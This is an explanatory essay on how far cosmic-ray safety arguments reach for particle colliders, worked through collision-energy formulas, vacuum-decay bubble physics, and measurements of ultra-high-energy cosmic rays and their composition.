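# Particle collisions beyond nature's: how far cosmic-ray safety arguments reach for a star-powered civilization

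## The question and the physics it needs

The natural-experiment argument is that an experiment is safe if nature has already done the equivalent many times without catastrophe. Physicists have used it mainly to judge the safety of particle colliders, machines that drive subatomic particles into one another at nearly the speed of light. Cosmic rays, which are protons and atomic nuclei from space, cause similar collisions when they strike the Earth, the Sun and other bodies in space, and the fastest carry far more energy than any machine has yet given a particle. In 2008, before switching on its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, asked five physicists to re-examine the safety case. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) based much of its answer on cosmic rays. Stars and planets have survived these collisions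 for billions of years, so the LHC's less energetic ones should do no harm.

Cosmic-ray safety arguments are reassuring as long as natural collisions are more energetic than a machine's. In *Vacuum Stability*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut describes how he and Martin Rees came to ask, in 1983, what happens when they are not. The most energetic cosmic-ray collisions on Earth reach about seventy times the energy of the LHC's. Hut thinks accelerators could exceed that energy later this century, and they would then create conditions that had never arisen naturally on this planet. He and Rees found reassurance in collisions between two cosmic rays in space, which are more energetic still. A civilization with the power of a star and room for a machine as wide as a planetary system might exceed those energies too. How far the argument applies to such a civilization depends on the argument's assumptions.

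### Three premises

1. Nature has made collisions of the same kind as the machine will make.
2. Nature has made enough of them.
3. A catastrophe would have left a trace that we could see.

If all three are true and we see no trace, the machine is safe. Each can fail while the other two hold.

It is hard to show that a cosmic-ray collision is the same kind as an engineered one, because the two must match in more than energy. Hut and Rees had dealt with collisions between elementary particles, and in 1984 Hut found that he needed a separate analysis for machines that accelerate whole heavy nuclei. Ellis and colleagues point out that a new heavy particle made at the LHC would tend to move slowly, whereas the products of a cosmic ray hitting a body at rest travel onward at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth. An advanced builder could add other differences, such as making many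 particles converge on one point at the same instant. The forum essay *Destroying the universe* treats such collisions as wholly untested by cosmic rays.

Simple statistics show why the argument needs enough natural collisions. If n collisions of the right kind have happened in nature without disaster, and each had an unknown chance p of causing one, the chance of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n. A machine that makes M collisions over its lifetime therefore runs a risk of at most about 3M/n, at 95 percent confidence. For the LHC this is tiny, since Ellis and colleagues estimate that natural collisions have already equalled some 10³¹ complete LHC programmes. If M is anywhere near n, the bound allows almost any risk, and if n is zero there is no bound.

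A process that consumed stars one at a time would leave a trace, because astronomers could look for gaps in the sky. A process that destroyed everything would leave no one to observe it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg on how to assess risks of very low probability, describes the "cosmic ray argument" and a complication that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had found in it three years earlier. Observers can exist only where the catastrophe has not yet happened, so our survival would look the same to us whether such catastrophes were very rare or we had been very lucky. The bound of 3M/n has the same problem because it uses our survival as data.

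### Energy, and how much of it a collision can use

Particle physicists measure energy in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt, about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A GeV is 10⁹ eV and a TeV is 10¹² eV. "Ultra-high-energy" cosmic rays are those above about 10¹⁸ eV. Because mass and energy are interchangeable, physicists also use these units for mass, and a proton's mass is 0.94 GeV. The protons and neutrons in a nucleus share its energy. An iron nucleus of 10²⁰ eV has 56 of them, so each carries less than 2 × 10¹⁸ eV and strikes a proton with correspondingly less energy than a single proton of 10²⁰ eV would.

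Not all of a particle's energy is available to make new things. Momentum has to balance, so when a fast particle hits a stationary one the debris must keep moving forward, and that motion ties up most of the energy. The part left over is the centre-of-mass energy, written √s. In units where the speed of light is 1, two particles with energies E₁ and E₂ and momenta p₁ and p₂ have

s = (E₁ + E₂)² − (p₁ + p₂)²,

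a quantity on which all observers agree, however they are moving. If the target has mass m and sits still, then for a projectile of very high energy E this reduces to √s ≈ √(2Em). If two equal beams meet head-on, their momenta cancel, nothing has to keep moving, and √s ≈ 2E.

A cosmic-ray proton of 10¹⁷ eV (10⁸ GeV) striking a proton at rest gives √s ≈ √(2 × 10⁸ × 0.94) ≈ 14,000 GeV, or 14 TeV. The LHC's designers aimed for the same 14 TeV by colliding two protons of 7 TeV each. The cosmic ray needs about 7,000 times as much energy as the two beam protons combined to reach the same √s. The gap widens at higher energies because, with a stationary target, √s grows only as the square root of the incoming proton's energy, so a hundredfold increase in that energy raises √s tenfold.

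Three energies recur in discussions of what a giant collider might do. The lowest is the LHC's, which has reached 13.6 TeV. The second is the Higgs instability scale, about 10¹⁰ GeV on best-fit measurements, beyond which present theory allows the field that gives particles their mass to slide into a different state. The highest is the Planck energy, where gravity between single particles becomes strong. *SETI at Planck Energy* (Lacki 2015), a study of whether astronomers could detect alien accelerators, gives it as 1.22 × 10²⁸ eV, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV. That is about two billion joules, which Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares to a full tank of petrol. The two formulas show how energetic the colliding protons must be to reach each of these energies.

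| | √s | Energy of each proton, head-on | Energy of one proton, target at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 1.36 × 10⁴ GeV | 6.8 × 10¹² eV | 1 × 10¹⁷ eV |
| Higgs instability scale | about 10¹⁰ GeV | 5 × 10¹⁸ eV | 5 × 10²⁸ eV |
| Planck energy | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV | 6 × 10²⁷ eV | 8 × 10⁴⁶ eV |

The Higgs scale is some 700,000 times the LHC's energy, and the Planck energy is another billion times higher. Two cosmic rays of 5 × 10¹⁸ eV, a typical energy for the ultra-high-energy kind, would reach the Higgs scale in a head-on collision. A single ray striking a star would need hundreds of millions of times the highest observed energies, which are around 10²⁰ eV. At the upper energies, the natural-experiment argument therefore has to rely on chance collisions between cosmic rays in space, because the bombardment of planets and stars provides little evidence. The last figure in the table, 8 × 10⁴⁶ eV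 for one proton, equals about half a minute of the Sun's entire output, so nobody would build a Planck collider with a stationary target.

Reaching the required energy is not enough, because most collisions at that energy will not produce the reaction of interest. Physicists express how likely a reaction is as a cross section, the effective target area that a particle presents for that reaction. Multiplying the cross section by the machine's particle luminosity, its capacity to produce collisions, gives the number of events per second. The cross section for two protons colliding at LHC energies is roughly 10⁻²⁵ square centimetres. For reactions in which gravity dominates at the Planck energy, Lacki uses 3.3 × 10⁻⁶⁵ square centimetres. At a particle luminosity that produces a billion ordinary proton collisions a second, one such reaction would occur about every 10²³ years.

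### The vacuum and the critical bubble

The most serious hazard concerns empty space. In quantum field theory, every kind of particle is an excitation of a field that fills the universe, and the vacuum is the state with no excitations. Most fields are zero in the vacuum, but the Higgs field has a nonzero value everywhere, which determines how heavy electrons, quarks and other particles are.

A plot of the energy stored in the Higgs field against the field's value can be pictured as a landscape. Our vacuum lies at the bottom of a valley, where a small push causes only a small wobble. The LHC makes such wobbles when it produces Higgs particles. There may be a deeper valley on the far side of a hill. If so, ours is a metastable vacuum, which is stable against small disturbances but is not the lowest-energy state. Vacuum decay is the change from a metastable vacuum to a lower-energy one, in a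 bubble that grows at nearly the speed of light. Inside the bubble, particle masses would be different, and atoms as we know them could not exist.

It is not certain that a deeper valley exists. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, uses the best current measurements of the Higgs mass, the top quark mass and the strength of the strong nuclear force to place the top of the hill at a field value of about 10¹⁰ GeV. Within the uncertainties of those measurements, the hill could lie much farther out, or the vacuum could be stable. The curve comes from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, caution that the curve extrapolates this theory far beyond anything experiments have tested. A single undiscovered heavy particle could reshape the hill or remove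 the valley.

A metastable vacuum can decay spontaneously because quantum mechanics allows a field to tunnel through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. The rate depends steeply on the barrier's height and width, and for the Higgs field it is negligible. Scientific American reports a 2017 calculation that gave one chance in 10⁶⁰⁶ of a bubble of decayed vacuum having reached us by now, and a 2024 update that lowered this to about one in 10⁸⁶⁸. A collider might instead concentrate enough energy to carry the field in a small region of space over the barrier.

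Getting a region over the top is not sufficient, because the region must also be large enough to grow. The bubbles in a fizzy drink obey the same rule, as *Destroying the universe* explains: making the surface of a bubble costs energy, filling its volume with gas releases energy, and in a small bubble the surface wins. For a vacuum bubble of radius R, let σ be the energy per unit area of its wall and ΔV the energy that each unit of volume releases by changing state. A bubble at rest then has the energy

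E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4π/3)R³ΔV.

The first term is the energy of the bubble's wall, and the second is the energy released by its interior. Since R³ eventually outgrows R², E rises to a peak and then falls without limit. The peak is at R₀ = 2σ/ΔV, where E = 16πσ³/(3ΔV²). A bubble smaller than R₀ shrinks and vanishes, and a larger one expands by itself. The bubble at the peak is called the critical bubble, and its energy is the least that a machine must supply. Spontaneous tunnelling has no external source of energy, so it has to produce a larger bubble, of radius 3σ/ΔV, in which the energy released by the interior equals the energy of the wall.

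These formulas assume a wall that is thin compared with the bubble, which describes the Higgs case poorly, so Strumia solved the field equation numerically. He found the same pattern: the field at the centre must exceed the value at the top of the hill, and the raised region must be wide enough for the energy released to exceed the energy needed to stretch the field between inside and outside. For an instability scale of 10¹⁰ GeV, the critical bubble needs about 500 joules, which an electric kettle uses in a fraction of a second, but its radius is only about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ metres, billions of times smaller than a proton. In particle units, 500 joules is 3 × 10¹² GeV, about three hundred times the instability scale. That scale is a value of the field, and a collision with √s of 10¹⁰ GeV would supply only about a three-hundredth of the energy a bubble needs. Strumia also finds that the energy must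 arrive as roughly a thousand Higgs particles acting together.

As far as anyone knows, nothing could stop the bubble once it started, and its speed means it would give almost no warning. Our past light cone is the set of places and times from which a signal at light speed could have reached us by now. A bubble that began well inside it would already have arrived, so for vacuum decay the natural-experiment argument can count collisions in distant galaxies as well as nearby ones.

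Physicists have long considered two other collider hazards, microscopic black holes and strangelets. Robert Jaffe and three colleagues examined both, along with vacuum decay, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was commissioning its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. A microscopic black hole should evaporate almost at once, but a stable one that came to rest inside the Earth might slowly swallow the planet. A strangelet is a hypothetical clump of matter containing many strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet might convert the matter it touched into more strange matter.

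### A builder with a star's power

A star-powered civilization commands about as much power as the Sun emits. The idea goes back to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who classified civilizations by their energy use in 1964. His Type II, as Jason Wright summarises it in *Dyson Spheres* (2020), can command everything its star emits. *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole* (2021) puts that at 4 × 10²⁶ watts. The usual proposal for collecting this power is a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of structures around the star. Lacki suggests that a civilization might use such power for an accelerator out of curiosity about how gravity and quantum mechanics fit together, if no smaller machine can settle the matter. In a survey by Stone and colleagues, some physicists named accelerators with the radius of the Sun among the technologies that might set off vacuum decay.

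If energy use keeps growing by 1 to 3 percent a year, humanity would become a Type II civilization in 1,000 to 3,000 years, according to an estimate cited in *A Dyson Sphere around a black hole*. People who expect this sooner generally expect artificial intelligence to bring it about. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, and Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, judge the construction of Dyson spheres quite feasible given improved automation. The forum essay *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* lists "individual superintelligences controlling vast resources", meaning AI systems far more capable than people, among the actors that could cause vacuum decay by design or by accident. The essay assumes this ability without offering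 a machine design, so a superintelligent builder is best treated as a premise of the question.

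## Measured cosmic rays: the highest energies nature is seen to reach

Comparing a collider with nature requires knowing how much energy cosmic rays carry and which particles they are. Both are hard to measure at the highest energies. Suliga and Farrar (2026), in *Lightest and heaviest nuclei as keys to the origin of ultrahigh energy cosmic rays*, put the arrival rate of ultra-high-energy rays at less than one per square kilometre per century. At that rate, a detector of one square metre would record less than one hit every hundred million years on average. Physicists therefore use the atmosphere as the detector and spread instruments over thousands of square kilometres to observe what each particle does to the air.

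### How an air shower reveals its energy

A cosmic ray that enters the atmosphere soon hits the nucleus of an air atom and produces a spray of new particles, which hit more nuclei. This cascade, called an extensive air shower, grows until its particles have too little energy to make more, then fades.

Fluorescence telescopes and surface arrays both observe the shower. The telescopes record the faint ultraviolet light that nitrogen molecules give off when the shower excites them. The light at each point along the track is proportional to the energy the shower loses there, so adding it up gives the energy deposited in the air. Physicists then correct for neutrinos and energetic muons, which carry some energy into the ground. The telescopes work only on clear, moonless nights, about 15 percent of the time. Surface arrays work day and night, but they sample the shower only where it reaches the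 ground.

The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina, the largest in the world, combines both. It has 1,600 water tanks spaced 1.5 kilometres apart across 3,000 square kilometres, with telescopes at the edges overlooking them. *The Energy Spectrum of Ultra-High Energy Cosmic Rays across Declinations -90° to +44.8°* (Abdul Halim, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how physicists calculate energy from the tanks' signals. For a steep shower, they estimate the signal 1,000 metres from its centre and correct for the shower's angle. They convert the corrected signal into an energy using 4,703 showers that the telescopes also recorded. The method needs no theory of how particles interact at energies beyond any accelerator's reach. The energy scale remains uncertain by 14 percent, which shifts √s by only about 7 percent when the target is at rest.

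The Telescope Array in Utah observes the northern sky. Its main array covers 700 square kilometres with 507 plastic scintillation counters, which flash when charged particles cross them. It too uses fluorescence telescopes to set its energy scale.

### The record events

In 1991 Fly's Eye, an early fluorescence experiment in Utah, recorded the most energetic particle detected so far. *Detection of a Cosmic Ray with Measured Energy Well Beyond the Expected Spectral Cutoff* gives its energy as (3.2 ± 0.9) × 10²⁰ eV, or 51 joules, about the energy of a tennis ball moving at 150 kilometres an hour. The shower it produced in the atmosphere contained more than 2 × 10¹¹ electrons and positrons at its peak. According to *Ultra High Energy Cosmic Rays* (2007), most of the uncertainty in the energy comes from the distance between the telescope and the shower, because a nearer shower needs less energy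 to look equally bright. Even if the shower were much nearer than the analysis indicated, the particle's energy would be about 2 × 10²⁰ eV.

The second most energetic cosmic ray on record struck the Telescope Array's surface detectors on 27 May 2021, and the collaboration named it Amaterasu, after the Japanese sun goddess. Its energy was 2.44 × 10²⁰ eV, with a statistical error of 0.29 × 10²⁰ eV and a larger systematic error that extends further downward than upward. Unger and Farrar (2023), in *Where Did the Amaterasu Particle Come From?*, adopt 1.64 × 10²⁰ eV as a conservative value and note two Auger events that agree with Amaterasu's energy within the errors. Such particles are rare, but Amaterasu is not the only one. No later observatory has reported one clearly above the 1991 event, so the highest energy observed in nature remains 2 or 3 × 10²⁰ eV.

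### Where the spectrum falls away

Cosmic rays become scarcer as energy rises, and the decline suddenly steepens near the highest observed energies. Abdul Halim and colleagues measured this steepening with about 310,000 events above 2.5 × 10¹⁸ eV. Doubling the energy reduces the flux per unit of energy about eightfold just below 4.8 × 10¹⁹ eV and about fortyfold above it.

*Recent Findings from the Telescope Array Experiment* (Kim, 2026) summarises 16 years of data that put the cut-off higher, at about 6.8 × 10¹⁹ eV. The two observatories' spectra differ by about eight standard deviations across their full fields of view. Errors in the Telescope Array's energy scale could reduce the difference to 5.6 standard deviations, which is still far too large to be chance. The difference nearly disappears when the comparison covers only the sky that both observatories cover and leaves out regions where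 the Telescope Array has found an excess of events. Kim concludes that more of the highest-energy rays arrive from the northern sky than from the southern.

Auger's data do not show such a difference, although its view extends well into the northern sky. In the northernmost strip, however, Abdul Halim and colleagues find the steepening at (6.9 ± 2.0) × 10¹⁹ eV, which is compatible with either observatory's cut-off. The two collaborations have continued to look for an instrumental cause, testing different calibrations and assumptions about the incoming particles in *Updated comparison of the UHECR energy spectra measured by the Pierre Auger Observatory and the Telescope Array* (2025). This dispute matters little for collider safety because it affects how many rays arrive near 10²⁰ eV, and both collaborations agree that some do.

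### Protons or nuclei

The identity of the particles matters much more. A new heavy particle would normally come from a collision between one nucleon (a proton or neutron) of the ray and one of the target, and each nucleon in a nucleus has only a share of the total energy. If the 1991 particle was a proton that hit a proton at rest,

√s ≈ √(2 × 3.2 × 10¹¹ GeV × 0.94 GeV) ≈ 775,000 GeV, or 775 TeV.

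If it was an iron nucleus, each of its 56 nucleons carried 5.7 × 10¹⁸ eV. The energy available to each pair of nucleons falls by a factor of √56, to about 100 TeV. The same calculation gives the following values for other energies and for nitrogen, which has 14 nucleons.

| Cosmic ray | √s if a proton | √s per nucleon pair if nitrogen | √s per nucleon pair if iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 event, 3.2 × 10²⁰ eV | 775 TeV | 207 TeV | 104 TeV |
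| Amaterasu, 2.44 × 10²⁰ eV | 677 TeV | 181 TeV | 90 TeV |
| Auger's steepening, 4.8 × 10¹⁹ eV | 300 TeV | 80 TeV | 40 TeV |

If the record cosmic ray was a proton, its collision energy of 775 TeV exceeds the LHC's 13.6 TeV by a factor of 57, close to the factor of seventy that Hut gives. If it was an iron nucleus, the factor is below eight. CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider would collide protons at roughly 85 to 100 TeV, which an iron nucleus with the record energy would only just match.

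The depth at which a shower peaks helps identify the particle that started it. A nucleus behaves roughly like a bundle of separate nucleons, each with a fraction of the energy, and weaker showers use up their energy sooner. An iron shower therefore peaks higher in the atmosphere than a proton shower of the same total energy. Its peak depth also varies less from one event to the next because the many smaller showers average out, as *Measurement and Interpretation of UHECR Mass Composition at the Pierre Auger Observatory* (2025) explains. Chance variations are still so large that physicists can rarely identify a single particle and have to rely on statistics from thousands of them.

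The Pierre Auger Collaboration (2026), in *Depth of Maximum of Air-Shower Profiles above 10^17.7 eV*, measured the depth at which 58,453 showers peaked, using 17 years of telescope recordings. It gives depth as the grams of air per square centimetre above the peak. If the mix of particles stayed the same, the average peak would move 55 to 60 grams deeper for each tenfold increase in energy. Below about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ eV it moved 82 grams deeper, so the particles were getting lighter as energy rose. Above that energy it moved only 26 grams deeper, so they were getting heavier. The spread between showers also fell from 60 grams to 30. These trends do not depend on the details of any simulation, and the collaboration takes them as strong evidence against the old assumption that ultra-high-energy rays are mostly protons. Boncioli (2025), in *A new view of UHECRs with the Pierre Auger Observatory*,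 reaches the same conclusion from 20 years of the observatory's results.

The mass of the nuclei is less certain, because inferring it from depth requires simulating collisions that no accelerator can reproduce. Sibyll 2.3e, one of the models the collaboration used, yields mostly nitrogen above 10¹⁹ eV and no significant iron at any energy. Another, EPOS LHC-R, yields about half iron at the highest energies. *Probing hadronic interactions at the 100 TeV scale with the Pierre Auger Observatory* (2025) finds that current models still cannot describe air showers consistently. The measurements also stop well below the energies of the record events, since the most energetic shower in the sample had 1.17 × 10²⁰ eV.

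The Telescope Array's data, by contrast, are compatible with protons. In Kim's comparison with simulated showers from single elements, the proton curves fit both the average depth and the spread. This is weaker evidence than Auger's, because the sample has few events above 10¹⁹ eV and agreement with pure protons does not exclude a mixture. The arrival directions of the array's 19 events above 10²⁰ eV are also hard to explain with protons. Protons at these energies should travel fairly straight, yet the events do not line up with nearby concentrations of galaxies. Kim reports that explaining the mismatch requires either nuclei heavier than iron or, for protons and helium, unusually strong magnetic fields between the galaxies.

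A few protons may remain among the nuclei. Suliga and Farrar fitted Auger's data with a model in which protons carry about 5 to 10 percent of the cosmic-ray energy above 10¹⁹ eV, and their numbers fall off near 1.2 × 10¹⁹ eV. Adding these protons improved the fit by more than seven standard deviations, though the fit was still imperfect. A proton of that energy hitting another at rest gives √s of 150 TeV, eleven times the LHC's. This is a more cautious estimate of nature's margin than the factor of 57, which depends on a guess about the identity of one particle in 1991.

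The uncertainty matters little for the LHC, because the 10¹⁷ eV protons that match its collision energy are common. A 100 TeV collider corresponds to a proton of about 5 × 10¹⁸ eV, in the range where Auger finds the nuclei becoming heavier. Such collisions have probably occurred in nature, but the highest natural collision energy might exceed the collider's by anything from almost nothing to a factor of eight. Composition matters even more in head-on collisions between two cosmic rays, where √s is proportional to the energy rather than its square root, so iron nuclei in place of protons lower it by a factor of 56.

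### What limits a natural accelerator

Measurements at Earth leave open whether nature makes more energetic particles elsewhere. In 1984 the astrophysicist Michael Hillas set out a simple limit. A magnetic field bends a charged particle's path into a circle, and the circle widens as the particle gains energy. Once it is wider than the region that accelerates the particle, the particle escapes. For a particle with Z times the proton's charge e, in a region of radius R with magnetic field B, the greatest energy is about

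E = ZeBRc,

where c is the speed of light. With B in gauss and R in centimetres, this is 300 ZBR electronvolts. (A fridge magnet's field is about 100 gauss.) Large, weak fields can therefore do as well as small, strong ones.

Energy losses also limit how much energy a particle can reach. A charged particle on a curved path emits synchrotron radiation, and for a given particle the power lost grows as the square of both its energy and the magnetic field. Even if the accelerating electric field is as strong as the magnetic field allows, a proton loses energy as fast as it gains it at about 1.6 × 10²⁰ eV divided by the square root of the magnetic field in gauss. A stronger magnetic field therefore confines particles better but also makes them lose energy faster. The two formulas give these rough ceilings for protons, using representative fields and sizes for the usual candidate sources.

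| Possible accelerator | Magnetic field | Size | Hillas limit | Synchrotron limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface of a magnetar | 10¹⁵ gauss | 10 km | 3 × 10²³ eV | 5 × 10¹² eV |
| Surroundings of a giant black hole in an active galaxy | 10⁴ gauss | 3 × 10⁹ km | 9 × 10²⁰ eV | 2 × 10¹⁸ eV |
| Radio lobe of an active galaxy | 10⁻⁵ gauss | 3 × 10¹⁸ km | 9 × 10²⁰ eV | 5 × 10²² eV |
| Outflow of a gamma-ray burst | 10⁴ gauss | 10⁹ km | 3 × 10²⁰ eV | 5 × 10²⁰ eV |

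A magnetar is a neutron star with an extremely strong magnetic field. By the Hillas criterion alone, it could accelerate protons to higher energies than anything else in the table, but a proton circling near its surface would lose energy to radiation so fast that it could not reach the energy of an LHC proton. Any acceleration to record energies must happen farther out, where the field is weaker, or along the field lines, where the proton's path curves less.

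Active galaxies contain giant black holes that swallow gas and often eject jets. Radiation is a serious obstacle to particle acceleration close to the black hole but hardly matters in the radio lobes, the huge clouds of thin plasma that the jets inflate. In the lobes, shock waves and turbulence accelerate particles much more slowly than in the formula's ideal case, so the real maximum energy is probably lower.

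In gamma-ray bursts, the flashes that accompany some collapsing stars, the motion of the outflow raises the energy particles can reach. Lacki cites evidence that the outflowing material moves so fast that its energy is 100 to 1,000 times its rest energy. The table assumes a factor of 300 and uses the field measured by an observer moving with the outflow. A particle that reaches 1.6 × 10¹⁸ eV for that observer has 300 times as much energy when measured from Earth.

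The observed record lies within the range of these estimates. Lacki, drawing on Hillas, estimates that real astronomical objects can accelerate protons and neutrons to at most about 10²¹ eV. A proton of that energy striking one at rest would give √s of about 1,400 TeV, a hundred times the LHC's. The Higgs instability scale would still be some 7,000 times higher.

Since the Hillas limit is proportional to charge, a source that can accelerate protons to a given energy can accelerate iron to 26 times that energy. Physicists therefore describe sources by rigidity, a particle's energy divided by its charge. Suliga and Farrar argue that the sources are mergers of two neutron stars. In their account, the nuclei reach their greatest energy about a day after the merger, when the debris has spread to about 10⁹ kilometres and its field is weak enough for acceleration to exceed synchrotron losses. They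 predict a maximum rigidity of 5 to 7 × 10¹⁸ volts in the bulk of the debris, and their fit to Auger's data gives 7.2 × 10¹⁸ volts.

The maximum rigidity has a large effect on nature's margin. Most nuclei have about half as many protons as nucleons, so at the maximum rigidity each nucleon carries around 3.5 × 10¹⁸ eV, whatever the element. Against a proton at rest, that gives √s of about 80 TeV, six times the LHC's and slightly below the range for the Future Circular Collider. The cut-off is gradual, so some particles exceed it, but they quickly become rare. The 1991 particle's rigidity was more than 40 times the fitted maximum if it was a proton, but less than twice the maximum if it was an iron nucleus. Suliga and Farrar suggest that it and Amaterasu were heavier than iron, which would lower the ratio further. The data slightly favour a few such nuclei at the sources, but a fit without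 them is nearly as good. If the account is right, the record events are poor evidence that nature has made proton collisions at 775 TeV.

### Whether the journey or the source sets the cut-off

A very energetic cosmic ray also loses energy on its way here. Space is full of microwave light left over from the early universe, and a typical photon of this cosmic microwave background has less than a thousandth of an electronvolt. A proton of 10²⁰ eV moves so fast that, in its own frame of reference, the same photon has around 10⁸ eV. At roughly that energy, a photon can turn part of the proton's energy into a pion, a short-lived particle with about a seventh of the proton's mass. The proton typically loses around a fifth of its energy each time. Kenneth Greisen, Georgiy Zatsepin and Vadim Kuzmin predicted the effect in 1966, soon after the discovery of the background, and physicists call it the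 GZK effect.

Nuclei lose energy too, mostly because photons break pieces off them. *Giant Atmospheric Showers Detected by the Yakutsk Extensive Air Shower Array* (2025) puts the expected drop in flux for protons and nuclei above 5 × 10¹⁹ eV. The highest-energy rays that reach us must come from fairly near, within about 100 megaparsecs (about 330 million light years) according to Suliga and Farrar. For the 1991 event, Bird and colleagues give about 30 megaparsecs.

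The 1991 event once seemed to count against the effect. *The Extremely High Energy Cosmic Rays*, a 1998 review, reports that the Fly's Eye spectrum fitted a cut-off near 4 × 10¹⁹ eV except for this one particle. The experiment's successor, HiRes, established the drop at five standard deviations, as *Development of the Reconstruction Procedure of the Fluorescence detector Array of Single-pixel Telescopes* (2025) recounts. Nobody now doubts that the flux falls, but it is still unclear how much of the fall is due to particles losing energy on the journey and how much to sources reaching their maximum energy.

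Composition also helps identify the cause of the cut-off. If the sources made protons far above 10²⁰ eV and the microwave background removed them, many of the survivors just below the cut-off should be protons. The Telescope Array's proton-like showers and higher cut-off fit this explanation. If the cut-off instead reflects the sources' maximum rigidity, protons should disappear first, then helium, then heavier nuclei, each at an energy proportional to its charge. Auger's data show this kind of sequence, from which Abdul Halim and colleagues infer that the sources are rather similar and share a narrow range of maximum rigidity. Auger has the better composition data, so the sources' limits probably explain a large part of the cut-off, although the GZK effect must still operate on anything that travels far enough.

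The cause of the cut-off matters for a safety argument. If particles are cut off because they lose energy on the way to Earth, distant galaxies contain particles more energetic than any that reach us, and their collisions could count as evidence about vacuum decay. If the limit comes from the sources, the energies observed at Earth are close to the highest that nature achieves.

### What happens inside the sources

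Measurements of arriving nuclei can't establish the highest energy nature reaches, because a nucleus's energy at arrival is only a lower limit on its energy at the source. In Suliga and Farrar's model, a nucleus may lose nucleons to the light around the source before it escapes. The most energetic particles might never escape. Astronomers also can't easily trace a ray to its origin, because magnetic fields bend its path and, by Suliga and Farrar's estimate, delay it by thousands of years. A brief outburst that produced it would be long over. Explanations of Amaterasu therefore differ widely. Unger and Farrar treat it as a fragment of an iron nucleus, while *Cosmic Clues from Amaterasu* (2025) considers a blazar, an active galaxy with a jet pointing towards us, as the source and allows for a slight breakdown of special relativity that would prevent the ray from losing energy on the way.

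Neutrinos give a less obstructed view of the sources because they cross the universe without deflection and lose energy only through its expansion. Nuclei produce them when they break up around their source. Kim reports that the Telescope Array found no ultra-high-energy neutrino in 16 years of data, which sets an upper limit on their flux. Until detectors collect enough of them, only theory can estimate the energies inside the sources and how often the crowded rays there collide with one another. Strumia thinks these collisions are far more frequent than those in open space.

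## The survival record: how many collisions nature has already made

Physicists can estimate how many collisions nature has made at a given energy from the measured flux of cosmic rays. Most rays hit matter that is nearly at rest, such as a planet's air or a star's surface. These collisions are extremely common, but none on record has exceeded 10⁶ GeV. Two cosmic rays that collide head-on in space can reach about 10¹¹ GeV, but this is so rare that the number of collisions is useful only when counted across the visible universe and over its whole age.

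### Collisions with planets and stars

Nature has already made far more collisions at the LHC's energy than the LHC will. Ellis and colleagues compare the natural total with the 10¹⁷ proton collisions expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its lifetime. A cosmic ray of 10¹⁷ eV or more strikes each square centimetre of the Earth's surface about once in 600,000 years. Over 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10²² strikes on the whole planet, equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area and has undergone the equivalent of a billion programmes. Multiplying by 10¹¹ stars in our galaxy and 10¹¹ similar galaxies gives 10³¹ programmes since the universe began, with some 3 × 10¹³ more every second.

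The last step assumes that cosmic rays strike stars in other galaxies about as often as they strike the Sun. If they struck those stars a million times less often, 10²⁵ programmes would remain. The count falls at higher energies because a tenfold increase in √s requires rays a hundred times as energetic, which are roughly 10,000 times rarer. At 140 TeV, nature would have completed about 10²⁷ programmes if the rays are protons. The record from stationary targets ends at 775 TeV, the collision energy of the 1991 event if the incoming particle was a proton.

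### Collisions between two cosmic rays

Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, extended the record to much higher energies by counting collisions between cosmic rays. They found that the region inside our past light cone had survived about 10⁵ collisions at 10¹¹ GeV or more and concluded that the chance of an accelerator triggering vacuum decay was negligible.

Their method requires only four quantities. If space contains n rays per cubic metre, and each presents a target of area σ to the others, then a ray moving at the speed of light c meets nσc others per second. Multiplying by n gives the collisions per cubic metre per second, and multiplying by a volume V and a time T gives the total:

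N ≈ n²σc × VT.

The calculation for rays above 10²⁰ eV, using the approximate flux that Strumia gives, runs as follows.

1. The flux above an energy E is about 50 × (10¹⁸ eV/E)² rays per square kilometre per year per steradian, a unit of solid angle of which the whole sky contains 4π. At 10²⁰ eV this is 0.005. Multiplying by 4π and dividing by c gives n ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻²⁴ per cubic metre, or one ray in a cube 53,000 kilometres on a side.
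2. Strumia takes the cross section to be 1/s, which in ordinary units is (ħc)²/s, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At √s = 10¹¹ GeV this gives σ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁵⁴ square metres.
3. The collision rate n²σc is then about 5 × 10⁻⁹² per cubic metre per second.
4. For T, Strumia uses 10 billion years, and for V a cube 10 billion light years on a side. Their product is 2.7 × 10⁹⁵ cubic metre seconds.

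The result is about 14,000 collisions.

The cross section is so small because it covers only hard collisions, in which a single constituent of one particle hits a single constituent of the other (quarks or gluons, for protons) with most of the available energy. The ordinary cross section for two protons is about 10²⁴ times larger, but in nearly all ordinary collisions the energy is spread over many constituents, and no pair comes near 10¹¹ GeV. The figure of 10³¹ LHC programmes is based on ordinary collisions, so it cannot be compared directly with the 14,000.

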